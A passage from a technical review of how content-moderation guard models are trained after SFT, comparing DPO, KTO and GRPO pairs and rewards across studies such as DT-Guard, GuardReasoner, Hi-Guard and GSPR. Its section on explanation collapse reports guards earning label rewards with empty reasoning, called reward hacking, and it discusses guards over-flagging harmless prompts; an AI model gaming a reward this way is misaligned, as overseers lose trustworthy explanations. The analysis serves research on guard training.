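where *λ* is the weight for that kind of output. This is greatest when *u* is zero and shrinks in both directions. With *β* = 0.1, an output whose log ratio is 20 away from the reference point has about 42% of the maximum influence. If a good output has become much less likely, KTO therefore starts to ignore it, whereas DPO gives more weight to a pair that has moved the wrong way. Ignoring such an output helps if its label is wrong, but hurts if the item is simply difficult.

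KTO was slower than DPO in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' experiments. It added 1.5 to 4.5 hours to SFT, depending on the model, while DPO added 0.5 to 1.5 hours. Both methods used *β* = 0.1, and KTO ran on seven GPUs and DPO on six.

### Sorting items by the guard's own mistakes

In *DT-Guard*, Liu and colleagues use three rollouts per training item to decide how to train on it. If all three verdicts are correct, they skip the item because the guard has little to learn from it. If all three are wrong, the item goes to a second round of SFT, with a written explanation that leads to the correct answer. If one or two are correct, it goes to DPO, with a correct rollout as the chosen output and each distinct wrong one as a rejected output.

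They argue that a guard that sometimes classifies an item correctly already has the necessary ability but uses it inconsistently, so it should benefit from training that compares its correct and incorrect attempts. A guard that always gets the item wrong has no correct attempt to compare.

Three rollouts give only a rough measure of this difference. Suppose the guard has a 20% chance of getting an item right on each rollout. It will fail all three 51% of the time and get a mixed result 48% of the time, so chance largely decides whether the item goes to SFT or DPO. An item the guard gets right 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of going to DPO.

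The table shows F1 after each stage, for the averages and for three of the prompt test sets.

| Test | First SFT | SFT on failed items | DPO on mixed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both sides | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.878 |
| Ten prompt sets | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.886 |
| Seven response sets | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.870 |
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |
| XSTest, prompts | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
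| Sorry-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |

DPO added 1.4 points to the overall average, more than three times as much as the second round of SFT, but part of this gain recovered losses from that round. The second round of SFT had lowered the score by 6.3 points on ToxicChat and by 6.9 on XSTest, which checks whether models overreact to harmless prompts. DPO regained 3.7 points on ToxicChat and 6.2 on XSTest. These two sets account for almost half of DPO's gain on prompts, and the final guard still scores slightly lower on both than it did after the first round of SFT.

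One possible explanation is that training on persistent failures made the guard flag too much, and DPO corrected this. The F1 scores can't confirm it because they don't distinguish misses from false alarms. Both stages helped on other sets, such as Sorry-Bench.

Liu and colleagues say that DPO suits the mixed items better than more SFT would, but they didn't test this. They could have run SFT on the correct rollouts from the same items, for the same number of steps, and checked whether F1 still reached 0.878. Without that run, the 1.4-point gain could come from learning what was wrong with the rejected outputs or from more practice on useful items.

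### GuardReasoner's weighted pairs

*GuardReasoner* (Liu et al.) uses a similar method but puts more emphasis on difficulty. The researchers started with about 127,000 items from four existing safety datasets. They gave GPT-4o each item with its correct labels and had it write the reasoning that led to those labels. They then used SFT to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on this reasoning.

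The trained model writes several outputs for each item. The researchers keep an item only if the outputs include at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and choose one of each at random to form a pair. They leave out items that the model always gets wrong. Each pair's DPO loss has a weight

$$\alpha = 1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{incorrect}}-k_{\text{correct}},\,\gamma)$$

where the two *k* values count the incorrect and correct outputs, and the function Norm scales their difference to between −*γ* and *γ*. With the setting they used, *γ* = 0.2, the weight runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The hardest items therefore count at most one and a half times as much as the easiest. Choosing which items to include is a much stronger intervention, since every item left out has a weight of zero.

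To include mistakes that the main model might not make, the researchers trained three more models, each without one of the smaller datasets, and collected mixed items from those too. This gave between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs, depending on the size of the main model.

The next table gives average F1 across the three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
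|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with reasoning | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| Followed by DPO on the model's own pairs | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| Followed by DPO with the other models' pairs added | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

The full preference stage added 0.97, 0.67 and 0.70 points. Pairs from the other models contributed about 0.45 points at every size, which for the 3B and 8B models was more than the gain from the model's own pairs alone. This fits a suggestion by Kazemi Rad and colleagues that their DPO and KTO gains might have been small because the training needed more rejected outputs, or more varied ones. But adding pairs from other models increased both the number and the variety, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

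The average also hides differences between tasks. The 1B model's F1 rose by 3.0 points on refusals. It rose by 1.3 on harmful responses but fell by 1.4 on harmful prompts, so its average over the two harmfulness tasks hardly changed. The 3B and 8B models gained between 0.7 and 1.5 points on each harmfulness task, which is better evidence that the preference stage can improve moderation itself.

Adding reasoning to SFT made a larger difference. The smallest, middle and largest reasoning models scored 6.3, 8.3 and 4.5 points higher, respectively, than the better of two baselines trained only on labels. DPO added a small further gain, as it did for Kazemi Rad and colleagues.

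Even that small gain doesn't come from DPO alone, because Liu and colleagues added the SFT loss, multiplied by 2, to the DPO loss to keep the model from collapsing. They set *β* to 0.01, a tenth of the value Kazemi Rad and colleagues used. At the start of training, DPO therefore pushes up the log probability of each token in a typical chosen output with a weight of about 0.005. The SFT loss has a weight per token of 2 if it is summed over the output, or about 0.008 (2/260) if it is averaged over an output of 260 tokens, the average length for the 8B model.

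On either assumption, SFT initially pushes the model toward the correct output more strongly than DPO does. The preference stage was therefore also a round of SFT on hard items, and no run isolates the effect of that SFT. The researchers probably had good reason to include the SFT term, since Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevents DPO from lowering the refusal rates of safety-trained chat models.

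### Weighting the verdict and learning from failures

DPO isn't the only way to make a guard concentrate on its verdict. Ordinary SFT gives a short verdict little weight next to a long explanation. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, change this by giving different tokens different weights. Their guard classifies images, and its loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_t M_t L_t}{\sum_t M_t}$$

Here *L_t* is the ordinary cross-entropy for the token at position *t*, and *M_t* is its weight. Verdict tokens get a high weight and explanation tokens get a low one. If the explanation has 200 tokens with a weight of 1 each and the verdict has one token, increasing the verdict's weight from 1 to 20 would raise its share of the total weight from 0.5% to 9%. A weight of 200 would raise its share to half.

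This method needs only labels and explanations, not rejected outputs. Xu and colleagues found that increasing the verdict's weight improved performance at first and then reduced it. They attribute the decline to the model overfitting to the verdict and neglecting other information in the correct answer.

SafeVision has less of an imbalance to correct than a guard that writes long explanations, because the researchers made each category name a single token and limited the reason to fewer than 30 words. The output format also puts the verdict before the reason, so the reason can't help the guard classify a new image. Learning to write reasons may still affect the model during training.

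After training the guard with the weighted loss, the researchers apply DPO. They run the guard on the 5,988 validation images and collect every failure. For each one, the rejected output is the guard's wrong answer, and the chosen output comes from the pipeline that wrote the training answers. They can therefore use even images that the guard would always get wrong.

The two outputs may then differ in style as well as in verdict, because different models wrote them. DPO can lower its loss partly by training the guard to imitate the pipeline's wording. Pairs sampled from one model, as in DT-Guard, are less likely to have this problem.

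Xu and colleagues tested their full training pipeline but didn't test DPO separately. On their own test set, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 63.1% accuracy when trained on their data without the pipeline and 91.8% with it. A 13-billion-parameter model went from 85.7% to 93.0%. These gains come from the weighted loss, DPO and several rounds of data cleaning together, so they are weak evidence of the value of verdict pairs.

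### Using disagreement between other models

The methods so far find hard items from the guard's own mistakes. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, start with disagreement between other models. Their guard checks a question with an image, a model's written reasoning and its final answer. The reasoning can be dangerous even if the answer is harmless. In one example, a model works out how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box, then tells the user to contact a professional.

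Three models each wrote an analysis and labelled the item safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The researchers used their votes to divide the training data:

- When all three agreed, the item went to SFT. There were 4,625 of these.
- When they split two to one, the item went to DPO, with a majority output as the chosen one and the minority output as the rejected one. There were 4,950 of these.
- When all three disagreed, experts picked one correct output and one typical wrong one. There were 287 of these, which the researchers saved for a second round of DPO.

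For that second round, they also ran the guard on the earlier DPO data and looked for cases where its preference conflicted with the label. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decided whether the guard or the label was wrong. If the guard was wrong, its output became the new rejected output. This added 726 pairs.

Disagreement between models can show that an item is ambiguous, but it also makes the label less reliable. Suppose three models choose between two labels, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A unanimous vote would be right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one majority would be right only 80% of the time, so one DPO pair in five would teach the guard the wrong verdict. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual figures will differ, and Xiang and colleagues also screened the data. Still, split votes produce less certain labels, and training on them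 with DPO can make the guard overconfident about them.

The final guard reached an F1 of 93.1% at detecting unsafe reasoning. That score reflects all three training stages and the new dataset, so it doesn't measure DPO's contribution.

The table summarises how the five studies build their pairs.

| Study | Items | Chosen output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | All 400 training queries | Answer corrected by hand | Three flawed answers, some with the correct verdict |
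| DT-Guard | One or two of three rollouts correct | Correct rollout | Each distinct wrong rollout |
| GuardReasoner | At least one correct and one wrong output | Random correct output | Random wrong output, with more weight on harder items |
| SafeVision | Failures on the validation set | Answer from the data pipeline | The guard's wrong answer |
| GuardTrace-VL | Split votes, then remaining errors and expert-labelled items | Output with the accepted label | Minority output, the guard's own error or a typical wrong output |

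### Hard items and wrong labels

An item can look hard because the guard misjudged it or because its label is wrong. Suppose 50 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong, and the guard reaches the correct verdict on 90% of items, regardless of how they are labelled. It will disagree with about 45 of the wrong labels and 95 of the right ones. Wrong labels make up 5% of the dataset but 32% of the apparent failures, so a developer who trains only on failures trains on a much higher share of wrong labels.

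Liu and colleagues found signs of labeling errors in the test sets for GuardReasoner. They asked three people to relabel items where the guard had disagreed with the original label, and showed them the guard's predictions and explanations. The 8B model's average F1 was 84.1 against the original labels and 91.0 against the corrected ones. If the corrections are right, many of the guard's apparent errors were due to incorrect labels.

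The true effect is probably smaller. The annotators saw the guard's argument for its own verdict, which could have persuaded them, and they didn't recheck items on which the guard and the label agreed. But the training data come from some of the same dataset families as the tests, so they probably contain similar errors.

The selection methods handle this risk differently. GuardReasoner leaves out items that the model always gets wrong, which should remove some bad labels, but gives extra weight to those it usually gets wrong. DT-Guard sends consistent failures to SFT and repeats them more often than other items, so any wrong label among them has a stronger effect. To reduce this risk, experts checked the new labels when a language model consistently disagreed with the original ones. SafeVision removes images during data cleaning when a weighted vote of four models doesn't support the label,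 and GuardTrace-VL uses a larger model to settle conflicts.

However, if the checking models make the same mistakes, cleaning will discard correct labels on the items where they would help a guard most. Expert review is safer for these items but expensive, and Xiang and colleagues used it for only 287 of their 9,862 training items.

### Three changes in one stage

When researchers add a preference stage after SFT, they usually change three things at once. The guard trains for longer and on new outputs, the training data is weighted toward hard items, and the loss compares correct and incorrect verdicts. An improvement in F1 could come from any of these.

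Four runs from the same SFT model, each with the same number of training steps, would help to separate them:

1. More SFT on correct outputs for randomly chosen items.
2. More SFT on correct outputs for the hard items.
3. DPO on pairs from the hard items, with equal weights.
4. DPO on the same pairs, with extra weight on the hardest.

Comparing runs 1 and 2 would show the effect of choosing hard items, comparing runs 2 and 3 the effect of adding DPO and the rejected outputs, and comparing runs 3 and 4 the effect of the weighting. If the DPO loss includes an SFT term, as GuardReasoner's did, run 2 is even more important.

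The published ablations for DT-Guard and GuardReasoner compare the model before and after the preference stage, but don't include runs 1 or 2. GuardReasoner's ablation also has no version with equal weights, so it can't show whether the formula for *α* helped.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues come closest to holding the items fixed, because they used the same 400 queries for SFT and for the preference stage. Their marginal gains therefore can't come from a better choice of items, although they could come from extra training or from the new outputs. The small gains are weak evidence that the DPO loss contributes little by itself, because the dataset was small, many of the rejected outputs weren't the model's own mistakes, and some pairs had the same verdict on both sides.

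The comparisons also use F1 at a single threshold for each guard. In the Arabic experiments by Zbib and colleagues, DPO changed how often a model refused without making it much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Some of the gains here could likewise come from a change in how often the guards flag content. Testing this would require comparing the SFT and DPO guards at the same false positive rate, or across all thresholds.

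## Reinforcement learning with rewards computed from labels and policies

DPO trains a guard on pairs that the developer collected beforehand. With GRPO, the guard generates new outputs during training, and a program scores each one, usually by comparing the output's verdict with the item's label.

### How GRPO turns a label into a training signal

For each item, the guard writes *N* rollouts, which earn rewards *R₁* to *R_N*. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the group's average:

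$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

Suppose the guard writes eight rollouts on the car-chase request, and six reach the labelled verdict. If the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. The less common outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would be +2.65, and the others would have −0.38 each. If all eight reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero.

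Training then maximises

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio *ρ_i* is the rollout's current probability divided by its probability when the guard generated it. Raising *ρ_i* increases *J* if the advantage is positive and decreases *J* if it is negative. Once *ρ_i* has moved more than *ε* from 1 in the direction that increases *J*, clipping removes any further gain, which keeps one batch from changing the guard too much. The last term is the same penalty as in RLHF for moving away from the reference model.

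For a one-token verdict and large groups, GRPO's average push on the log-odds of the correct label is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the guard gives that label. This is GRPO's weight on the item, which can be compared with the weights from cross-entropy and DPO.

| Weight on the item | *p* = 5% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| DPO at the start of training (*β* = 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
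| GRPO | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Cross-entropy concentrates on items the guard gets wrong, while GRPO concentrates on items where the guard's verdict varies across rollouts. With small groups, GRPO often learns nothing from the hardest items because every rollout is wrong and gets the same reward. If each rollout has a 5% chance of being correct, there is a 66% chance that all eight in a group are wrong.

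A program that compares a verdict with a label ignores how well the explanation reads, unlike a reward model trained on preferences. The program's reward is wrong only if the label is wrong or the program fails to find the verdict in the model's output.

Even so, GRPO compares outputs only within one item, so adding the same number to all eight rewards doesn't change the advantages, just as *f(x)* cancels in DPO. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number has no effect either, which matters for an operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the operator gives a reward of 10 for a correct verdict on a violation and 1 for a correct verdict on a harmless item. If six of eight rollouts on a violation are correct, the rewards of 10 and 0 have an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33, so the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as with rewards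 of 1 and 0. To make misses count more, the developer has to include more violations in the training data, weight the advantages afterwards or leave out the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues leave it out in GSPR, where the advantage is the reward minus the average.

### Meta's experiments

Liu and colleagues at Meta tested GRPO on three violation tasks from the company's production data. They mainly used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads text and images, and Qwen3 8B. The prompt presents the policy to the guard in steps and can include account details such as country and follower count.

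Meta's expert reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. The main finding is that guards trained by GRPO alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat guards trained by SFT on tens of thousands. The GRPO sets had 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3.

The comparison may favour GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe the GRPO training examples as high-quality and say they sampled them in the same way as their ground-truth dataset. They don't say the same of the SFT data, so some of the gap could come from better labels or a closer match to the test data.

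GRPO also helped when applied after SFT, raising R@P90 by 5 to 15 percentage points when SFT had used thousands of examples. The gain was smaller when SFT had used tens of thousands. The researchers attribute this to SFT restricting the range of outputs the guard explores. The advantage formula suggests how this could happen, because a guard that gives the same verdict in every rollout produces no training signal. The gain may also have shrunk because a better guard has fewer errors left to fix.

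Results depended heavily on the training settings. On Task 1, the guard scored 0.17 with 8 rollouts per item, 0.65 with 64, and 0.55 with 128. Task 2 improved less, from 0.53 with 8 rollouts to 0.63 with 32, and then levelled off. Larger groups of rollouts are more likely to contain both right and wrong verdicts. If a guard gets an item right 2% of the time, 8 rollouts have a 15% chance of including a correct verdict, while 64 have a 73% chance. Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 samples per update also increased R@P90 on Task 1 from 0.18 to 0.81. A developer who tried GRPO only with small groups and batches might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

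Liu and colleagues also tested whether GRPO teaches a guard anything new or only makes it choose its best answer more often. On Task 2, a single rollout from the SFT model was correct 72% of the time. When they sampled 32 rollouts, at least half were correct for 77% of the items. After GRPO, these figures rose to 82% and 83%. If GRPO had only made the guard more consistent, the second figure would have stayed close to 77%, so the usual verdict must have changed from wrong to right on some items.

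They also measured how often at least one rollout is correct, and treated this as a loose upper limit on what GRPO can achieve. That measure is of little use when there are only two possible verdicts, because a guard that flipped a coin would get at least one of eight rollouts right 99.6% of the time.

### When the explanation collapses

When the reward depended only on the final label, the guard's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, it wrote a brief or empty explanation followed by True or False. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the developer intended. Checking the label can't prevent it, because moderation has no equivalent of the compiler that tests a program or the rules for checking each line of a proof.

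The collapse also distorted their measurements of errors in the explanations, which they made with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, and a separate hallucination detector. The rate of factual errors fell during training, but mainly because shorter explanations make fewer claims. Guards trained by GRPO alone increasingly misread or invented instructions. Starting with SFT prevented this, but guards trained that way made more claims that the policy didn't support. Their explanations were well organised and argued for the labelled verdict, but they weren't based on the content.

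The researchers responded with a reward that has four equally weighted parts:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

The first part checks the verdict, and the second checks the output format. The third rewards explanations within a target length range. For the fourth, a language model or a human annotator checks the reasoning against a rubric. On a profile-matching task, for instance, the judge assesses whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly.

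The table shows F1 on Task 1, with the reported intervals in brackets.

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Length added | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Length and rubric added | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The rubric raised Qwen3's F1 by 12 points and improved both precision and recall. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but F1 also rose for the other model. Longer explanations alone did not change Qwen3's F1, which suggests that the content of the guard's explanations mattered more than their length. On Task 3, where the rubric labels came from human annotations, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by 4 points.

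When the guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the reasoning usually determines the verdict, which pushes the guard's probability scores towards 0 or 1.

### Sixty-one examples

Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the data further by choosing items on which the model's verdicts varied between runs. Before GRPO, they ran Qwen3 8B six times on each Task 1 training item. Items with mixed verdicts formed the disagreement set, items with six correct verdicts were classed as easy, and items with six wrong verdicts were classed as hard. DT-Guard sorts items in a similar way before DPO.

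| Training data for GRPO | Reported size | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The result fits how GRPO works, since the guard learns nothing from an item if all its rollouts agree. But the paper's counts don't add up. The 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy items total 703, not the reported 677, and the disagreement and easy items total 627, not the reported 601. Changing the easy count to 540 or the disagreement count to 35 would fix both totals, but the paper doesn't show which count is wrong.

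The researchers write that removing hard items consistently improved performance, but in their table it lowered both measures by 0.01. The F1 of 0.87 is also much higher than the 0.61 they report elsewhere for the same model and task. The intervals here are far narrower too, which suggests a different and larger test set.

Liu and colleagues conclude from this experiment that GRPO can be 100 times as data-efficient as SFT. GRPO needed about a tenth as much data as SFT in the earlier experiments, and the disagreement set is about an eleventh of the full set, so they multiply the two ratios. But the first ratio comes mainly from R@P90 results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the second comes from F1 and the area under the curve for Qwen3 8B. The filtering experiment has no SFT run, so it does not directly compare 61 examples under GRPO with thousands under SFT. It also lacks a run on 61 random items,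 which would show how much of the result came from selecting for disagreement.

The method could still save labelling, because finding items with mixed verdicts doesn't require labels. A company could run the model on unlabelled content and send only those items to experts. The filter also drops hard items, and some of those may be new kinds of violation that the guard doesn't yet detect.

### Putting the taxonomy into the reward

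A reward based only on whether content is safe or unsafe gives every wrong category the same score. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) presents Hi-Guard, a system for moderating posts on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with SFT first filters out safe posts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO then classifies the rest by choosing a path through a four-level taxonomy.

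In one of their examples, two girls write about sneaking into a bar. The correct path starts at "Minor", continues through "Inappropriate Behavior Involving Minors" and "Delinquent Social Atmosphere", and ends at "Underage Drinking". At each level *l*, the reward depends on the predicted category:

$$R^{(l)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it is correct} \\ -2^{\,l-1} & \text{if it is a sibling of the correct one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{l=1}^{4} R^{(l)}$$

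Siblings are categories with the same parent. If the guard gets the first three levels right but chooses a sibling behaviour, such as smoking, at the fourth, it scores (1 + 1 + 1 − 8)/4 = −1.25. If it picks the wrong domain at the first level, it scores (−1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = −0.25. Choosing the wrong sibling is therefore penalised more than choosing the wrong domain, and as much as confusing safe with risky content, which the researchers also set at −1.25.

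The researchers designed the reward this way because models most often confuse sibling categories. But with GRPO, this reward can reinforce worse errors. Hi-Guard uses four rollouts per item. If one chooses a sibling of the correct category, three choose the wrong domain, and all four follow the required format, the sibling error gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. Training would then make the wrong domain more likely. Such groups may be rare, since the prompt guides the model down the taxonomy and the researchers say that most errors are between siblings.

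The format reward adds another problem, because the guard would score higher with an invalid output than with one that gets three of four levels right. Correct structure adds 1, which brings the near miss to −0.25, while an output with no readable answer scores 0.

On the categories Hi-Guard had trained on, this reward raised its accuracy from 85.6% to 86.5% and its recall from 77.8% to 80.5%, but lowered its precision from 60.5% to 59.3%. The researchers didn't test the opposite design, which penalizes a near miss less than a gross error, so it isn't clear whether the unusual ordering helped.

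*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit to a guard model that checks short video advertisements on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. The model receives a reward of 1 if it names both the right scenario, such as misleading marketing, and the right type of violation within it, such as exaggerated income. It receives 0.5 if only the scenario is right.

GSPR gives credit for a correct safety verdict even if the category is wrong. Its reward is

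$$R = R_{\text{format}}\left(\alpha_1 R_{\text{safety}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{category}}\right), \qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2=1$$

A badly formatted output gets a reward of zero because the format score multiplies the rest. The table compares the three rewards for an item that breaks the policy, leaving out points for format and assuming *α₁* = *α₂* = 0.5 for GSPR.

| Output | Hi-Guard | BLM-Guard | GSPR |
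|---|---|---|---|
| Exact category | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbouring category | −1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated category | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Safe" | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |

### What the category reward adds

Li and colleagues report that GSPR's category accuracy is more than 45 percentage points higher than that of RSafe, an earlier guard trained with reinforcement learning, which they retrained on the same data. RSafe's prompt contains a fixed taxonomy, while GSPR's contains a sample of the categories from the taxonomy that applies to the item. GSPR's training covers 19 taxonomies with 167 policies.

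They tested each combination on data with taxonomies that GSPR had seen in training. The table gives average category accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 72.1 |
| RSafe | 30.2 | 21.7 |
| GSPR's prompt with RSafe's rewards | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| SFT on 1,383 explanations | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| The same SFT, then GRPO with the category reward | 78.3 | 77.9 |

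For Qwen2.5, GSPR scored 48 points higher than RSafe, but 37 of those points came from switching to GSPR's prompt, since a guard is unlikely to name the right category if the prompt doesn't list it. The difference between the last two rows is a better measure of what reinforcement learning adds, and it is 10 points for Qwen2.5 and 8 for Qwen3. GRPO also raised the accuracy of the safety verdict by about 4 points over SFT for both models.

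Training without a category reward could make a model worse at identifying the right category. Qwen3 chose the correct category 72.1% of the time before training and 66.0% after training on safety verdicts alone. Full GSPR training raised its category accuracy about 6 points above the untrained model's.

### Rewards for writing less

GSPR's explanations also became much shorter. For Qwen2.5, the average output fell from 291 words after SFT to 34 after GRPO, a larger drop than the one Meta treated as a failure. Li and colleagues present it as a gain in efficiency, and their guard was more accurate with the shorter outputs. Whether such short explanations are a problem depends on whether a human reviewer has to rely on them.

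Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, shorten explanations on purpose. Their guard classifies text, images, video and audio, and it judges both the user's prompt and the AI's response. Each correct verdict earns 0.5, and the following penalty applies only when both are correct:

$$R_{\text{long}} = b\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\,L-L_{\text{target}})}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

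*L* is the number of tokens in the output, *L*_target is the target length and *b* sets the maximum penalty. The guard receives no length penalty when its answer is wrong.

The penalty reduced the 7B model's average output from 280 tokens to 177 and hardly changed F1, which went from 86.1 to 86.4 on prompts and from 73.1 to 72.9 on responses. GRPO without the penalty had left the length at about its SFT level, unlike in Meta's experiments. This may be because Zhu and colleagues kept a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model, which had learned to write explanations, while Meta removed that penalty.

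A small penalty can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, but four are slightly too long and earn 0.95 instead of 1. The longer four then get an advantage of −1 and the shorter four get +1, the same as if four verdicts were right and four were wrong. On items the guard always classifies correctly, all the training signal would then come from length.

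In *AdaGuard* (2026), the guard rates how difficult each policy is and receives a reward for reasoning in full only on those it rates as hard. Skipping the reasoning on a hard policy lowers the reward more than reasoning needlessly on an easy one does. Training uses GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately before combining them, instead of normalising only the combined reward. This prevents a reward with a wide range from dominating the others.

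### Where preferences return

When a judge model scores explanations, training again depends partly on preferences between texts. If all the verdicts in a group are correct and the other rewards are equal, the judge's scores alone determine the advantages. GRPO then works like training on response-quality preferences, except that a model's scores replace human preferences.

The judge's rubric score can also offset the label. If each part of Meta's reward runs from 0 to 1, a correct verdict with a rubric score of 0 and a wrong verdict with a rubric score of 1 both earn 0.75, so training would treat them as equally good. A careful judge should rarely give a score of 1 to an argument for the wrong verdict, but borderline items can have good arguments on both sides.

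In BLM-Guard, the judge is a guide model that writes its own scoring principles for each case, based on the guard's reasoning, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. One such principle is how clearly the reasoning explains the cause of the risk. The guide model gives each principle a weight and scores the reasoning on it as 0, 0.5 or 1. Yang and colleagues intend this to keep the reward in line with the policy as it changes.

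The critique appears to have helped a great deal. After SFT, the guard named both the scenario and the violation type correctly for 78.3% of the test ads. GRPO with the rule-based and format rewards raised this to 80.1%, and adding the critique raised it to 91.4%. These figures are better evidence than the rise in the reasoning's consistency score from 0.78 to 0.85, because they don't depend on a judge. For the consistency score, a guide model based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated how well the reasoning followed moderation principles, which is close to what the training rewarded.

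The full guard was still poor at recognising harmless ads, passing only 78.1% of them. Yang and colleagues report no error margins, and the results come from their own benchmark.

They collected training items that the model got wrong in all four attempts, which is almost the opposite of Meta's approach. With a reward for the exact label alone, the guard would learn little from such items under GRPO. Partial credit and the critique can give different scores to rollouts that are all wrong, so the guard can still learn which is closest to correct. The algorithm skips any group in which all the scores are equal.

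A judge that is given the correct answer may reward an explanation for supporting that answer, even if nothing in the content supports it. Judges can also penalise accurate explanations for using offensive words, as Vecchi and colleagues found when general reward models scored explanations of hateful posts.

*IVT-Guard* (2026) limits what the judge can reward. The judge reads the model's reasoning with the final answer removed and gives a verdict. The model earns the extra reward only if its own verdict and the judge's both match the label. Good style alone doesn't earn the reward, but reasoning that invents evidence for the correct label still could. The model detects AI-generated content rather than policy violations, but a content guard could use the same check.

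### Policies absent from training

Hi-Guard's second test used 14 categories that were absent from training, to check whether the guard could apply new rules. In a version without the first-stage filter, GRPO on labels alone reached an accuracy of 62.7%, below the 72.0% of an SFT model. Adding the written rules to the prompt raised accuracy to 73.8%, and replacing the flat labels with the four-level paths raised it to 80.6%. The soft-margin reward raised accuracy only to 80.7%, although recall rose from 51.9% to 57.8%. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from the written rules and the four-level paths.

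The complete system scored 84.1%. Because 80% of the test posts were safe, a guard that never flagged anything would have scored 80%. Recall was 59.4% on the unseen categories, compared with 80.5% on familiar ones.

GSPR did better on four test sets with unseen taxonomies. The Qwen3 version chose the right category for 79.9% of items, compared with 76.5% before training and 75.2% after SFT. Its safety verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% before training. The verdicts on these tests therefore seem to depend little on the particular policy, so the tests can't show whether a guard's verdicts would change when a rule changes.

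Other researchers have started training for that directly. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) uses GRPO with a separate label for each combination of image and policy, so the model can be rewarded for calling an image "safe" under one policy and "unsafe" under another. *RePolicy* (2026) trains guards that monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The guard must first pick the applicable policy from a library that also contains irrelevant ones, and reinforcement learning rewards both that choice and the final judgement.

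Gains from such training may be narrow. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench raised a small guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but raised its scores on two other benchmarks only slightly. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark with changing rules, more than 20 models struggled when the rules contradicted what they had learned earlier.

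Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, a separate project with the same name as the earlier one, built training data around such changes. Some examples keep an agent's actions the same and alter the policy, while others keep the policy and alter the actions. A policy can have up to 100 rules, and the guard has to list every rule the agent broke. An exact list earns 1. Other valid lists with at least one wrong or missing rule earn

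$$R = -0.5 + F_{\text{set}} + 0.25\,F_{\text{seq}}$$

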